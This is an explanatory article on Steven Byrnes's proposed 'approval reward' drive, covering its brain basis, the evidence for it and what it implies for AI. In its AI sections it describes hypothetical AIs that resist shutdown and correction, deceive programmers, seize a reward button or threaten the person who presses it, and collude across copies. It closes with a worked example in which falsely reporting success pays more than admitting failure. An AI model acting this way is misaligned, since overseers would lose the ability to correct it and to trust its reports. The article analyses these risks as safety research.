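# Giving AI systems a reward that works like human social approval

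## What is approval reward, and why would anyone want an AI to have it?

Approval reward is a hypothetical inborn drive that makes people feel good when someone they like or admire thinks well of them, and bad when that person thinks badly of them. Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety and neuroscience, introduced the term in 2025. He argues that much of human honesty, pride and rule-following comes from this drive, and that a powerful AI without it would behave in ways most people would call psychopathic. He also thinks nobody yet knows how to write such a drive into software.

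The idea comes from essays that Byrnes published online between 2024 and 2026, without peer review. The brain mechanism behind the drive is his conjecture. The argument is still worth following because anyone who trains an AI by reward has to decide what to reward.

### How a reinforcement learner comes to want things

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a board game or a simulated warehouse. A separate piece of code, the reward function, outputs a number for how good or bad the current situation is. A learning rule then adjusts the agent so that actions that tend to come before high numbers become more likely.

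The reward function is usually a tiny part of the code. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes illustrates its effect with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, training makes AlphaZero better at winning. Swapping the two signs would make the same training improve its ability to lose, which in Othello amounts to mastering a different game.

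Most tasks, unlike board games, do not come with a score, and a reward that matches the designer's aim exactly (1 for success, 0 for everything else) can be hard to learn from. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, observes that designers often replace it with one that is easier to learn from.

Most actions also earn no reward when they are taken, as with an opening move in chess. Many agents therefore learn a value function, V(s), which estimates how much reward lies ahead from situation s. After each step, the learning rule moves V(s) slightly towards r + γV(s′), where r is the reward that just arrived, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant reward count for less. If the agent rated a position at 0.4 and rates the next one at 0.7, with no reward in between, the 0.4 rises slightly. Over millions of updates,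 wins at the end of games raise the estimates for the earlier positions that led to them.

In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a world model, which predicts what would follow from an action. This lets the agent plan by imagining several courses of action, rating each with its value function, and carrying out the one that rates best. The reward function typically corrects those ratings only after the agent has acted, so the two can disagree. Byrnes gives the example of an addictive drug in *Reward Function Design* (2025). The brain's reward function would rate the drug very highly, yet many people refuse ever to try it because their value function already rates the plan "become an addict" badly. Some addicts take naltrexone, which amounts to editing their own reward function. This is admirable in a person, but a programmer who was relying on the reward function they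 wrote for an AI would be alarmed if the AI edited it.

Byrnes thinks the human brain runs a version of model-based reinforcement learning that no one has yet reproduced. Its reward function consists of dozens of primary rewards, also called innate drives, such as "pain is bad" and "eating when hungry is good". In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he places these drives mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, old structures deep in the brain, and says that the cortex and several other areas do the learning. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses this picture and expects it to produce useful ideas for AI safety.

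Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do all the kinds of intellectual work people can. Brain-like AGI is Byrnes's name for a hypothetical AGI that would learn the way he thinks the brain does. Its source code would have a slot for a reward function, which its programmers could fill however they chose. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he calls the choice of reward function "by far our most important intervention point".

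*New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) makes two arguments for approval reward. The first is that good motives do not arise by default. If the reward function of a planning program like MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, always returned 0, the program would make random moves forever and would not come to care about justice. The second is that a careful upbringing is not enough. A brain-like AGI would keep learning after its release, so habits from a carefully chosen training environment would give way to whatever works in the real world, much as grown children in a distant city drop their parents' rules. The makers can still choose the reward function, even though they cannot choose the real world.

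All this assumes that AGI will come from reinforcement learning agents. Byrnes admits that this is the view of a small group, which he says includes Yann LeCun, Rich Sutton and David Silver. One reader replied that the question matters for language models too, since their developers rely increasingly on reinforcement learning after the initial training on text.

### Zoe, and three neighbouring rewards

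In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), the essay that connects approval reward to AI, Byrnes introduces the drive with the example of a man talking to his friend Zoe. While they have each other's attention, he feels good when she seems to feel good and bad when she seems to feel bad. Over many such moments, he comes to want Zoe to like him and what he is doing. The reward then spreads to similar situations, including ones where Zoe is absent and he only imagines what she would think.

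That last step is very important for what follows, and *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives an everyday example. Someone important made a puzzling remark to you an hour ago, and you have just realised it was a compliment. You feel pleased at once, though nothing outside your head has changed.

Byrnes suspects that a single brain circuit produces approval reward and three related rewards. He sorts the four by whether the recipient sees the other person as a friend or an enemy, and by whether the other person is thinking about the recipient.

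| | The other is not thinking of the person | The other is thinking of the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend or idol** | Sympathy reward: their happiness feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval reward: their good opinion feels good and their bad opinion feels bad |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude reward: their suffering feels good and their happiness feels bad | Provocation reward: picking a fight with them feels good |

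He calls these descriptions oversimplified, and the two rewards in the top row are not sharply separate. The 2026 *Notes* treat approval reward as a special case of sympathy reward, in which the friend is thinking about this particular person. He would leave the bottom row out of an AI, with some caveats.

Byrnes attributes many behaviours to approval reward. If Zoe's gratitude feels good, doing her a favour looks attractive, and so does making sure she knows who did it. The same reward therefore encourages people to seek credit, dodge blame and pursue status as well as to help. If Zoe and her circle admire honesty, being honest feels good, and so does scolding a liar.

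Approval reward still feels good when nobody else is around. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of a person whose friends like baggy jeans. The person gets a flicker of pleasure from wearing them by imagining, barely noticing it, how those friends would react. Byrnes calls this pleasure pride and guesses that a typical person might turn to it 10,000 times a day, though the figure is for effect and no one has measured it.

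Pride is closely tied to wanting to be a certain kind of person. People often want sweets and wish they didn't, or dislike homework and wish they liked it. Byrnes proposes that the wants people endorse as truly their own are, roughly, the ones their friends and idols would admire if they could see them. Friends can't see them, but on his account the brain's reward function takes thoughts as part of its input, so it can respond to a wish as readily as to an action.

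He calls a reward function behaviorist if it depends only on what the agent does and what happens outside it, and non-behaviorist if it depends partly on the content of the agent's thoughts and plans. Approval reward, if it exists, is non-behaviorist. Nearly every reward function in the research literature is behaviorist, with curiosity bonuses among the few exceptions.

### Saving for a car

For example, someone might put money aside every week to buy a car in three months. Byrnes thinks the usual description of this, that they accept something unpleasant now for something pleasant later, is probably wrong.

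Saving means going without some dinners and trips, which is unpleasant. But the saver is also proud of the plan. They tell friends about it, report on their progress, or at least imagine doing so, and each time they get a little approval reward that same day. If the reward outweighs the sacrifice, saving is pleasant on balance from the first week, and the learning rule treats it like any other pleasant activity.

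Byrnes extends this to an eighteen-year-old who signs up for a chemistry class to become a doctor in fifteen years. The learning rule described earlier cannot easily explain that choice, because it passes reward back from outcomes the agent has already experienced, and this student has never been a doctor. Something has to make the class attractive today, and Byrnes says it is almost always approval.

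Byrnes finds a hint of this in how people react when the approval is missing. Earning to give means taking a better-paid job in order to donate the money. He reports that outsiders tend to assume a person doing this is lying and wants the salary for its perks. The practice has become more common over the past decade, which he attributes to the growth of a community that admires it.

"Almost always" is a strong claim to rest on anecdotes. A saver might keep going because picturing the car is pleasant, without imagining an audience, and Byrnes himself accepts that people do some things purely as a means to an end they have in mind. The car story shows how approval could keep someone working on a long plan, but he has not run the experiments needed to show how often it does.

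### What goes wrong without it

A consequentialist desire is a desire about how the future turns out. For example, an AI might want cancer cured within ten years. If it is good at planning, it would see that getting money and more computers, staying switched on, and still wanting to cure cancer next year would all help. Hardly any of this is specific to cancer, so an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would want much the same things. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence, and it is the main reason many of them expect powerful AI to seek power and resist correction.

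An AI could resist its programmers without malice. In the 2026 *New version* of his introductory series, Byrnes argues that an able planner would prepare for their interference the way someone who suspects the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch. If the programmers are likely to shut it down when they discover its goal, it would plan for that risk, perhaps by deceiving them. Today's researchers fix a misbehaving agent by switching it off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work well for a while, then fail abruptly once agents can plan around it.

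Byrnes thinks an AI with no consequentialist desires would achieve very little, because getting things done mostly requires wanting them done. He also thinks a less careful company would soon overtake whoever built it. But he rejects the view that a capable AI must have only consequentialist desires, because people have a mixture of consequentialist and other desires, and they built science and the world economy.

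Some of Byrnes's readers doubt that the danger is real. One commented on the *6 reasons* essay that it seems quite feasible to build sophisticated AI that is not a ruthless maximiser, since developers are already doing so. Byrnes replied that an AI can imitate people or follow rules that people wrote, but he thinks neither takes it far beyond what people already know. To go further, he argued, it has to pursue outcomes. AlphaZero surpassed every human player that way, and it is a ruthless maximiser within its game. Much of the disagreement is about how far imitation can take an AI.

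People are an awkward case for Byrnes's side of the argument, because they plan years ahead and most of them still don't treat their neighbours as obstacles to remove. Byrnes considers the usual explanations, such as humans not being clever or reflective enough to be ruthless, and finds them wrong or vague. He mainly credits approval reward. It makes people feel proud of what they are doing and thinking right now, which gives them no reason to stockpile power for later. It also makes some profitable acts feel shameful even to consider. But he adds that the same drive produces ordinary consequentialist desires, such as wanting to impress a friend tomorrow, and that these can lead to scheming and lies.

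In the *Notes*, Byrnes argues that sympathy reward mostly produces a consequentialist desire for people to feel more pleasure and less pain, and that a powerful AI with only this desire might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. He looks to approval reward to counter this with respect for what people say they want and some pride in following their norms.

### Two intuitions that an AI might not share

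The *6 reasons* essay describes six intuitions that come naturally to people but that many alignment researchers, including Byrnes, do not expect of a powerful AI. Two of them bear directly on whether people could correct such a system.

People generally accept that their values will change. A student expects to care about different things at forty and does not see that as a threat. An agent with consequentialist desires has a reason to object to such a change, and Byrnes explains the difference by where desires about desires come from. In the consequentialist agent, they follow from its other desires. The main effect of wanting something is that one is more likely to get it, so an agent that wants cancer cured has a reason to keep wanting that, because losing the desire would make a cure less likely.

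He argues that in people, that opinion comes mostly from approval reward, through a reward function that responds to thoughts. Approval reward creates no particular pressure to keep an existing desire. If a person's friends and idols admire those who grow and reconsider, the person will want to do the same. This openness to change has limits, since nearly everyone welcomes maturing but dreads brainwashing.

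Byrnes thinks an AI would not learn to accept changes to its reward function, even if its programmers had altered it many times in training. At any given moment the AI has desires about the future, and those desires give it a reason to resist the next alteration, regardless of earlier ones. He concedes that his picture of people is a first approximation. Approval reward influences whom people admire, which in turn influences what they approve of, and this loop can mildly fix their values in place. A person who longs to impress someone next year also has the usual consequentialist reason to keep that longing.

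The other intuition is about how to help others. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, has remarked that if we were trying to help some creatures and they really disliked our way of helping, normal people would say we should try a different way. Byrnes agrees that they would, and says this is because approval reward makes it feel bad to be resented by those we are helping. An AI with a similar drive would presumably share the intuition.

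Without the drive, the creatures' protest has much less effect. An agent that wants them to be healthy in ten years will treat their dislike as a problem to manage, perhaps by persuading them or hiding what it is doing. Alignment researchers call an AI's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off corrigibility, and some of them hold that it is unnatural for any capable goal-seeking system. Byrnes thinks they are right about agents that lack approval reward.

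*Social drives 1* gives a human example of the conflict. If a harmless antidepressant existed, sympathy would give people some motive to slip it into an unhappy friend's drink against the friend's wishes. Approval reward gives them a motive not to, which is usually stronger.

This second contrast is incomplete, because people may also change tactics when they see the creatures' dislike as evidence that the help is not working. An agent that cared only about results could reason the same way. Approval reward adds a motive to stop even when the helper feels sure of being right. That case matters most with a machine that may well be overconfident.

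### Will future AI have it anyway?

Byrnes's answer depends on how people end up building AGI.

If AGI develops from language models, something like approval reward may already be present in them. These models learn largely by imitating human writing, and they show some of the behaviour that approval reward produces in people. Researchers disagree about how deep this similarity is. Byrnes takes no side, because he does not expect language models to become AGI.

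Theorists often study an ideal utility maximiser, an imaginary agent that gives every possible future a score and always picks the action with the highest expected score. Under the usual assumptions, Byrnes sees no way to build approval reward into such an agent so that it has the effects people know from experience. The difficulty is that the agent scores how things end up, while pride is about what one is doing on the way there.

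That leaves reinforcement learning agents, including brain-like AGI. He thinks these clearly will have no approval reward unless programmers deliberately write it into the reward function. Nobody knows how to do that. The details of the human version are still unsettled, and even a complete account might not transfer to a machine that does not grow up in a human body, at human speed, among other people. Competition could also discourage companies from trying.

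Byrnes argues in the essay that much of the disagreement between AI optimists and pessimists depends on whether future systems will have approval reward or something like it. He does not promise that successfully giving an AI this reward would make it safe. When a reader asked whether an AGI might cheat its own approval reward, or learn to fool the people whose approval it sought, he replied that he had strong concerns of the same kind and no proof in either direction.

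## How might approval reward work in the human brain, and how good is the evidence?

A reward for being admired is much harder for genes to specify than a reward for sugar. Taste signals go straight to the brainstem, where evolution could attach a reward to sweetness. Admiration has no nerve signal of its own, so a person registers being admired only as a thought in the cortex, and genes cannot specify in advance which thought that will be. Byrnes had puzzled over this problem since 2019, and *Neuroscience of human social instincts* contains his proposed answer.

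In his terms, the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he places the innate drives, are the steering subsystem. The cortex, striatum, amygdala and other areas that learn make up the learning subsystem, which starts out with almost no knowledge. It comes to hold everything a person knows about the world as an enormous web of unlabeled patterns. If Jun tells you that Xiu finds you cute, the pattern that becomes active is very similar to the one for hearing that Fang finds you cute, but you may feel quite differently about the two. Byrnes calls the question of how the steering subsystem reacts correctly to each pattern the symbol grounding problem.

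### From spotting a face to reading a feeling

The steering subsystem has some crude detectors of its own. Byrnes's main example is a brainstem circuit that reacts to the sight of a skittering spider. It responds to simple shapes and movements, so a centipede can set it off too. He supposes that similar detectors react to human faces, voices and ways of walking, and that any of them can switch on a signal that roughly means "I am thinking of a person". The rest of his proposal depends on this signal, which might be called the person flag.

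People also get jittery when someone tells them there is a spider behind them. Byrnes explains this with small learning circuits he calls short-term predictors. Each takes some of the cortex's activity as input and learns to predict one reaction of the steering subsystem, such as a jump in alertness. Whenever the real reaction occurs, the predictor adjusts to match it. After enough encounters with spiders, the thought of one makes the predictor fire, and its output can trigger the reaction without any spider in view. The person flag has a predictor too, so the flag can turn on when someone is alone and thinking about Zoe.

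A predictor that learned all the time would form false associations. For example, if a spider ran across the floor while you were daydreaming about Taylor Swift, the predictor would link the fright to Taylor Swift. In Byrnes's account, the brainstem first draws your attention to the spider, and the predictor learns only while you are attending to what your eyes see. When you imagine or remember a spider, the predictor still produces an output but does not update.

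The proposal centres on applying the same mechanism to feelings. The cortex has models of bodily feelings such as stress, pleasure and pain, which normally have to fit the signals from your own body. Byrnes suggests that when the person flag comes on, the steering subsystem withdraws attention from those signals for a fraction of a second. The models then settle on whatever fits your other thoughts, which at that moment are about Zoe. If Zoe looks stressed, your concept of stress becomes active.

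Another predictor takes these models of feelings as input. While you were attending to your own body, it learned that the feeling of stress goes with actual stress. Now it runs on your model of Zoe's feeling, without learning from it. Because the person flag is on, the steering subsystem can treat the output as information about her.

This predictor and the visual one can produce conflicting signals. Suppose your tyrannical boss is in an excellent mood today. The visual predictor has learned that talking to the boss is stressful for you, so it produces alarm. The predictor that reads feelings produces pleasure, because the boss seems pleased. Byrnes thinks the steering subsystem gets both signals and can use them separately.

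He calls the event a transient empathetic simulation, but warns that even this name may overstate what happens, because a learned association between Zoe and stress is enough, without taking Zoe's point of view. The mechanism also works only for feelings. If Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the steering subsystem can't use that fact, because it has innate signals for things like pain and goosebumps but none for saxophones.

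### A toy formula

Once the steering subsystem has an estimate of what the other person feels, it has to turn that into a reward. Byrnes draws this step as a circuit diagram. A simplified version in arithmetic would be:

reward = arousal × friend setting × feeling attributed to the other person

Arousal is the brief jolt of alertness when you notice this person, on a scale from 0 to 1. It reflects how much seems to be at stake. The friend setting runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a close friend. The feeling attributed to the other person runs from −1 for misery to +1 for delight. The numbers below are invented, and the other person looks equally happy in each row.

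| Who looks happy | Arousal | Friend setting | Attributed feeling | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An idol | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | +0.50 |
| A stranger on the bus | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | +0.01 |
| An enemy | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.7 | −0.39 |

If the idol frowned instead, the attributed feeling would become −0.7 and the reward −0.50. An enemy's misery would earn +0.39, which is schadenfreude.

Arousal and friendliness need separate terms because people can feel equally warm towards a neighbour and a boss while caring far more about the boss's mood. Byrnes used to think we want people's approval in proportion to how much we admire them, but he now thinks the stakes matter more. His nine-year-old son worked hard to impress his parents, but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him.

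The formula leaves out a good deal. Byrnes thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself, and that this is what people mean by feeling overwhelmed. He also suspects that "friend" and "enemy" correspond to two groups of cells that inhibit each other, like the cells for hunger and fullness in the hypothalamus, so crossing zero would change more than the sign. He can only partly explain what moves the friend setting. Good experiences with someone probably raise it, such as being fed by them when you are hungry.

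The formula also has no term for what the other person is thinking about, so by itself it describes sympathy. Byrnes explains approval by when the same circuit fires. It fires hardest when another person suddenly gets your attention, which tends to happen when they make eye contact, turn to face you, or walk up and say "hey". At those moments they are thinking about you, so the feeling your brain attributes to them is usually a feeling about you. Over time you learn to do whatever makes people look pleased when they look at you.

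This would explain how one circuit can produce different mixes of compassion and hunger for approval in different people. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but barely reacts to a voice across the room gets most of this reward while others are thinking about them, so they will tend to care more about being admired than about how others are doing. Byrnes suggests the reverse for many autistic people, who may react strongly to faces and voices at the edge of a scene but find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it.

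He fitted these stories to his impressions of people. He draws one prediction from them, that extraverts and thrill-seekers, who he thinks have low arousal responses, should care more about status relative to compassion than other people do. He says he has not checked this prediction and would not rely on it much.

### How an imagined audience becomes pride

A thought alone can also produce approval reward, because the outputs of the short-term predictors are among the inputs to the brain's reward function. A thought that resembles Zoe smiling at you can therefore produce some of the reward that the smile itself would.

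The imagined version is much weaker. If imagining the idol's smile brings an arousal of 0.09 instead of 0.9, the toy reward drops from 0.50 to 0.05. But ten such thoughts together bring as much reward as one meeting with the idol, and they take no effort. Byrnes noticed the habit in himself. When someone important to him compliments one of his essays, he gets a strong urge to reread it, which he considers a silly use of time. He eventually concluded that he was faintly picturing that person reading each paragraph and liking it.

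He explains self-image in the same way. Noticing a pain in your knee is different from thinking of yourself as a person with an injured knee, as though you were watching from outside. Thinking of yourself from outside is closely associated with how you look to other people, so it triggers approval reward or its opposite.

Suppose a man likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire people who love the outdoors, picturing himself on a walk feels good and picturing himself in bed with a novel feels slightly shameful. He will say that he loves walking and is addicted to trashy books. Among bookish friends, he would say that he loves reading but keeps giving in to restlessness. He could enjoy each activity just as much with either group of friends, but the group changes which desire he calls his own and which one he uses willpower to support.

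Because the reward depends on the feelings a person attributes to others, people can get it even when they badly misjudge what others feel. Byrnes describes an eight-year-old who begs him to watch him defeat a video game boss. Byrnes tells the boy flatly that he doesn't care. The boy wins, beams and thanks him for watching. On this account, the boy attributed to Byrnes the excitement he would have felt himself, and so enjoyed admiration that Byrnes didn't feel.

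### What brains and behaviour show so far

Byrnes is less confident in the later steps of his argument. He considers the two-part brain, the innate detectors, and the short-term predictors solid, and he feels fairly good about the brief simulation. He calls the specific social drives speculative and "oversimplified at best". The latest version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, from May 2026, is still a preprint.

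Nobody has observed the neurons that the proposal depends on most, those for the person flag and the friend setting. Byrnes guesses that both are in the hypothalamus, which has hundreds of small cell groups, many of them unstudied, but he claims no particular insight into where. Ordinary brain scans are poorly suited to finding them, because functional MRI blurs together thoughts that follow each other within a fraction of a second, and faster methods such as EEG are worse at locating activity. He proposes starting from an innate face detector, tracing where its signals go, and testing whether each destination is the person flag. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain would also help.

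Experiments on rats give the general idea some support. Márquez and colleagues (2015) found that rats in a T-shaped maze would choose the arm that helped another rat. Bartal and colleagues (2014) found that rats would free another rat from a restraint, but only if they were on friendly terms with it, which looks a lot like a friend setting. Byrnes points out, however, that neither result requires his circuit. Rats might make a particular squeak when they are happy, and hearing it could be a primary reward by itself. Neither experiment provides evidence that rats want to be admired, as both concern helping, and Byrnes is unsure whether rodents have that drive.

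Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, cites research showing that rats, mice and hamsters will work for the chance to fight, and come to prefer places where they have fought before. This fits Byrnes's provocation reward but has little bearing on approval.

Human imaging studies give more direct evidence. Heyes describes experiments in which adults rated faces or pieces of music one at a time and learned after each rating whether other people agreed. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, as food and money do, while disagreement activated areas that process punishment. Rybicki and colleagues (2022) compared learning which of two options a group of people preferred with learning which of two boxes would give more points, and found that both kinds of learning relied on the same dopamine-based mechanisms.

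So other people's agreement seems to act as a reward in the brain. This doesn't show that the reward is innate, because money activates the reward system too, and nobody is born wanting money. The experiments fit a learned taste for agreement as well as they fit approval reward. Agreement about a face is also quite different from the admiration of someone who matters to you.

Byrnes also cites psychopathy as evidence, and suspects that its usual cause is low physiological arousal. In the toy formula, cutting arousal from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces the reward from the idol's smile from 0.50 to 0.06, while drives that arousal does not multiply, such as hunger, keep their full strength. He connects this with the psychologist Martha Stout's conclusion, after almost twenty-five years of listening to patients harmed by sociopaths, that the best warning sign is an appeal for pity. Byrnes reasons that most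 people dislike being pitied because it is the opposite of being admired, but that for someone with little approval reward, it is just an effective way to get favours.

Stout's conclusion is a clinical impression, and Byrnes adds only two people he has known and believes are sociopaths. Heyes interprets psychopathy differently, citing Blair's (2017) finding that psychopaths are impaired at learning in general, including nonsocial learning. If so, they might care little about approval because they learned less from it as children. Distinguishing the two explanations would require measuring the same people's responses to praise, food and neutral learning tasks.

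### Do people want approval or prestige?

Some evolutionary psychologists, among them Robert Trivers, Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson, explain flattering self-images with an evolved instinct for self-deception. On this view, people pursue prestige and hide the motive even from themselves. Byrnes doubts that the brain could implement such an instinct. He thinks it isn't needed to explain the self-image of the man with his novels and his walks, which follows from which thoughts about himself feel good. Byrnes used to prefer a simpler explanation, that people talk themselves into believing they have the traits their friends admire, but he no longer does.

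A related view is that people do everything Byrnes attributes to approval in order to gain prestige. Suppose you have good news for Zoe. On this view, you want to tell her because she will think a little better of you afterwards. Byrnes says that the reward is her happiness as you tell her, and that her improved opinion is a side effect. He concedes that the two accounts predict almost the same behaviour and calls the dispute minor.

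That concession weakens his argument. If both accounts predict the same behaviour, everyday examples of people seeking credit and dodging blame, which make up most of his case, don't support his version over the other. The difference would also matter more to a programmer, who has to specify one reward or the other.

### Could children learn to like approval?

The more serious rival theory is that people value approval for its own sake but learn to do so rather than being born that way. In *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, the philosopher Cadenas (2023) proposes that children learn this through secondary reinforcement, in which something neutral becomes rewarding because it repeatedly occurs with a reward.

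He argues that a caregiver's mood is a good guide to what happens to a child, because happy parents bring food, warmth and touch, while angry ones bring loud noises. Babies' learning mechanisms can pick up these correlations early on. Children then use their parents' feelings to judge events, much as they use their own. They learn that happy parents are good and angry parents are bad in the same way they learn that chocolate is good and fire is bad. On this account, children come to value approval in itself without a special gene for it.

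Cadenas also gives reasons why sensitivity to approval would be useful. A scolding is a much safer way to learn about poisonous mushrooms than eating one. A farmer whose crop fails may not know whether to blame the seed, the soil or the weather, but an experienced neighbour can object to bad technique while the farmer is still planting. Evolution could have favoured an innate approval reward for these reasons, but people would get the same benefits if every child learned to like approval, so the benefits do not show whether the reward is innate or learned.

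Byrnes calls this kind of explanation convergent learning, meaning that everyone lives among people and so learns that good things happen when others like them. He rejects it because the desire to be liked appears early and reliably, varies in strength from person to person, and persists even when being liked brings no other benefit.

The early appearance of a liking for approval is weak evidence that it is innate, by Heyes's standard. She argues that early appearance points to an innate trait only if children have had too little experience to learn it, and a small child has seen happy and angry parents thousands of times. The persistence of the liking is a better argument, and it draws on something Byrnes says about imitation. If you admire someone who skateboards, the association may make skateboarding attractive to you for a while. But if you try it and no reward follows, your brain learns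 that their skateboarding is exciting and yours isn't. A liking for approval that came only from hugs and meals should fade in a similar way once the hugs and meals stopped.

A defender of Cadenas could answer that approval never quite stops bringing other benefits. Well-liked adults still get help, company and invitations, which might sustain a learned desire for approval. Much therefore depends on whether people still want approval when it clearly no longer brings those benefits. Byrnes says they do, based on observation. A controlled experiment would be difficult because no ethical study could raise children so that a parent's smile never predicted anything else.

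Whether people are born with approval reward or learn it also matters for AI. If it is innate, the makers of a brain-like AGI would have to program it in. If people learn it from more basic rewards, a machine with suitable basic rewards and attentive caregivers might learn it too, though Byrnes would expect the machine to lose the habit once it left their care.

Heyes mainly criticizes a different theory, Sripada and Stich's 2006 proposal that people inherit mental machinery specifically for norms, which detects local rules, stores them, and makes people want to obey them and punish violators. She argues that general learning, plus ways of thinking that children pick up from the people around them, can do the same things. Her criticism mostly doesn't apply to approval reward because it is not specific to norms. She even accepts that evolution made people more sensitive to social rewards than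 their ancestors were.

Heyes disagrees with Byrnes about the feelings that accompany norms. She thinks that people learn guilt, shame and righteous indignation from their culture. Her account of why people enjoy behaving well also involves no imagined audience. A Victorian child who stood up whenever an adult entered the room would get smiles and attention for it. After enough repetitions, the sensation of standing up at that moment would become pleasant in itself, even when no smile followed.

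Byrnes gives the example of someone who feels proud in baggy jeans. That pride might come from long habit, without any background thought of friends. If it instead comes from imagining the friends' reaction, it should fade once the wearer learns that they now find baggy jeans ridiculous, whereas pride from habit could last for years afterward. Byrnes allows that gut feelings can lag behind beliefs, so how quickly the pride fades would matter.

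### Who punished the first rule-breaker?

People punish others for breaking norms, even when the offence is as harmless as wearing ugly trousers. Byrnes first explained this the same way he explained norm-following. If Carol admires Doris, who values honesty, Carol will enjoy the approval she expects from Doris for scolding a liar.

One of his readers argued that approval reward could keep punishment going once it existed, but that something else must have started it. The scolding impresses Doris only if she already knows that people scold those who violate norms they care about. In a group where nobody had ever done that, Doris wouldn't take the scolding of a liar as a sign that Carol cared about honesty, so Carol would expect no approval and have no reason to begin.

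Byrnes replied with a two-step process that begins with a conflict involving no norms. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will order only one. Beth's lobbying threatens to spoil Alice's evening, so Alice's brain moves Beth towards the enemy end of the friend setting. Alice gets angry and lashes out. Scenes like this are so common that everyone learns that when one person is angry at another, the other is probably doing something the angry person dislikes.

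From then on, people can infer what someone cares about from what makes them angry. When Carol gets angry at Ella for lying, Doris concludes that Carol cares about honesty. Carol expects this, and the expectation feels good. She may even work herself up into real anger, or she may just act angry.

The dinner quarrel explains disapproval of harmless offences less well, because a stranger's choice of trousers doesn't affect anyone else. Heyes has a simpler starting point that might explain it. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar and often find surprises unpleasant. A child who sees someone behave oddly may feel uneasy and become unfriendly without intending to enforce anything. In one experiment, researchers told children aged four to thirteen that a group usually listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and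 gave reasons such as "that's not allowed".

Some evidence also suggests that people punish more when they have an audience. In laboratory games, people will pay to punish a player who cheats, even when everyone is anonymous and the cheat will never find out. Outside the laboratory, at least in Western populations, bystanders seldom punish at their own expense when nobody is watching. Heyes thinks the games exaggerate the urge to punish because the experimenter is always watching and the players want to make a good impression. Approval reward would produce this pattern, but so would deliberate calculation about how punishing someone affects one's reputation.

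Byrnes has not yet worked out how Beth's lobbying shifts the friend setting in Alice's brain, and the reader accepted his reply as plausible on the condition that he does.

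## Why not reward an AI whenever people approve of what it does?

A programmer who doesn't know how the brain turns other people's opinions into reward might instead reward the AI whenever a person approves of what it did. The person could press a button or rate the AI's answers, as people already do for chatbots. This reward would be behaviorist, since it ignores what the AI is thinking. Byrnes argues that it would teach an AI to care about looking good to whoever gives the reward.

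### A button on the wall

In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes imagines an AGI that gets its reward when someone presses a physical button. He compares the button to an addictive drug, since a few presses would make the AGI want more. This is especially likely if the AGI can watch the button on video, because it then sees a conspicuous event just before every reward, and the learning rule credits the press. The programmers should also switch off competing rewards, such as curiosity, and keep their promises about when they will press the button.

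The owner could then get work out of the AGI by telling it what would earn a button press, even if the AGI didn't care about the owner. In one of Byrnes's examples, the owner gives the AGI an account with $100,000 in it and promises to press the button a year after withdrawing $1 billion from that account. During that year, lawyers and accountants can look for anything illegal.

But an AGI that wants button presses has a reason to seize the button, or to drug or threaten the person who presses it, as soon as it can. Byrnes calls the scheme "a terrible plan", and analyses it because he expects people to be tempted to try it. One could ask the AGI to invent a better alignment method before it is powerful enough to do this, and reward a second copy for finding faults in the first one's proposals. Byrnes doubts this would work, because the two copies would gain more by taking over the buttons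 together than by winning the debate.

One reader contrasted this with the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In its example, a person presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot comes to value putting away rubbish and avoids pressing the button itself, since that might change its values. Byrnes thinks both outcomes are possible. He claims only that programmers could set things up so that an AGI wants button presses.

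The programmers could also hide the reward button. Suppose they pause the AGI after it sends an email, read the email, choose a score and restart the AGI with the reward already arriving. To the AGI, sending a good email would feel satisfying, like swallowing food when hungry, and there would be no button for it to want. But the reward would still depend on what the programmers thought of the email, and they can be wrong. In the *6 reasons* essay, Byrnes predicts that secretly rewarding a robot for following rules would give it a "desire to be noticed following the rules".

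### A false report of success

Suppose an AI has failed a task and has to report to its overseer, the person whose judgement determines the reward. Admitting the failure earns 0.2. Claiming success earns 1 if the overseer believes it, and −1 if the overseer finds out. If p is the chance of being found out, the average reward for lying is:

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

At a 20% chance of discovery, lying earns an average reward of 0.6, three times as much as telling the truth. Lying earns less than telling the truth only when the chance of discovery is above 40%.

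| Chance of discovery | Average reward for lying | Reward for admitting failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 60% | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The reward function is the same in every row. If the AI starts out as a clumsy liar and the overseer catches 60% of its false claims, training favours honesty. If it then learns to write more convincing reports and the overseer catches only 20%, the same training favours lying. The overseer may then catch fewer lies and could easily mistake that for progress.

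A harsher penalty helps up to a point. If the penalty for a discovered lie is 9 instead of 1, lying earns more than admitting failure only when the chance of discovery is below 8%. But overseers also sometimes accuse an honest AI of lying, and each false accusation would then bring the harsher penalty. Keeping the penalty at 1 and raising the reward for an admission to 0.8 would bring the threshold down to 10%, but an AI that failed and said so would then earn nearly as much as one that did the work.

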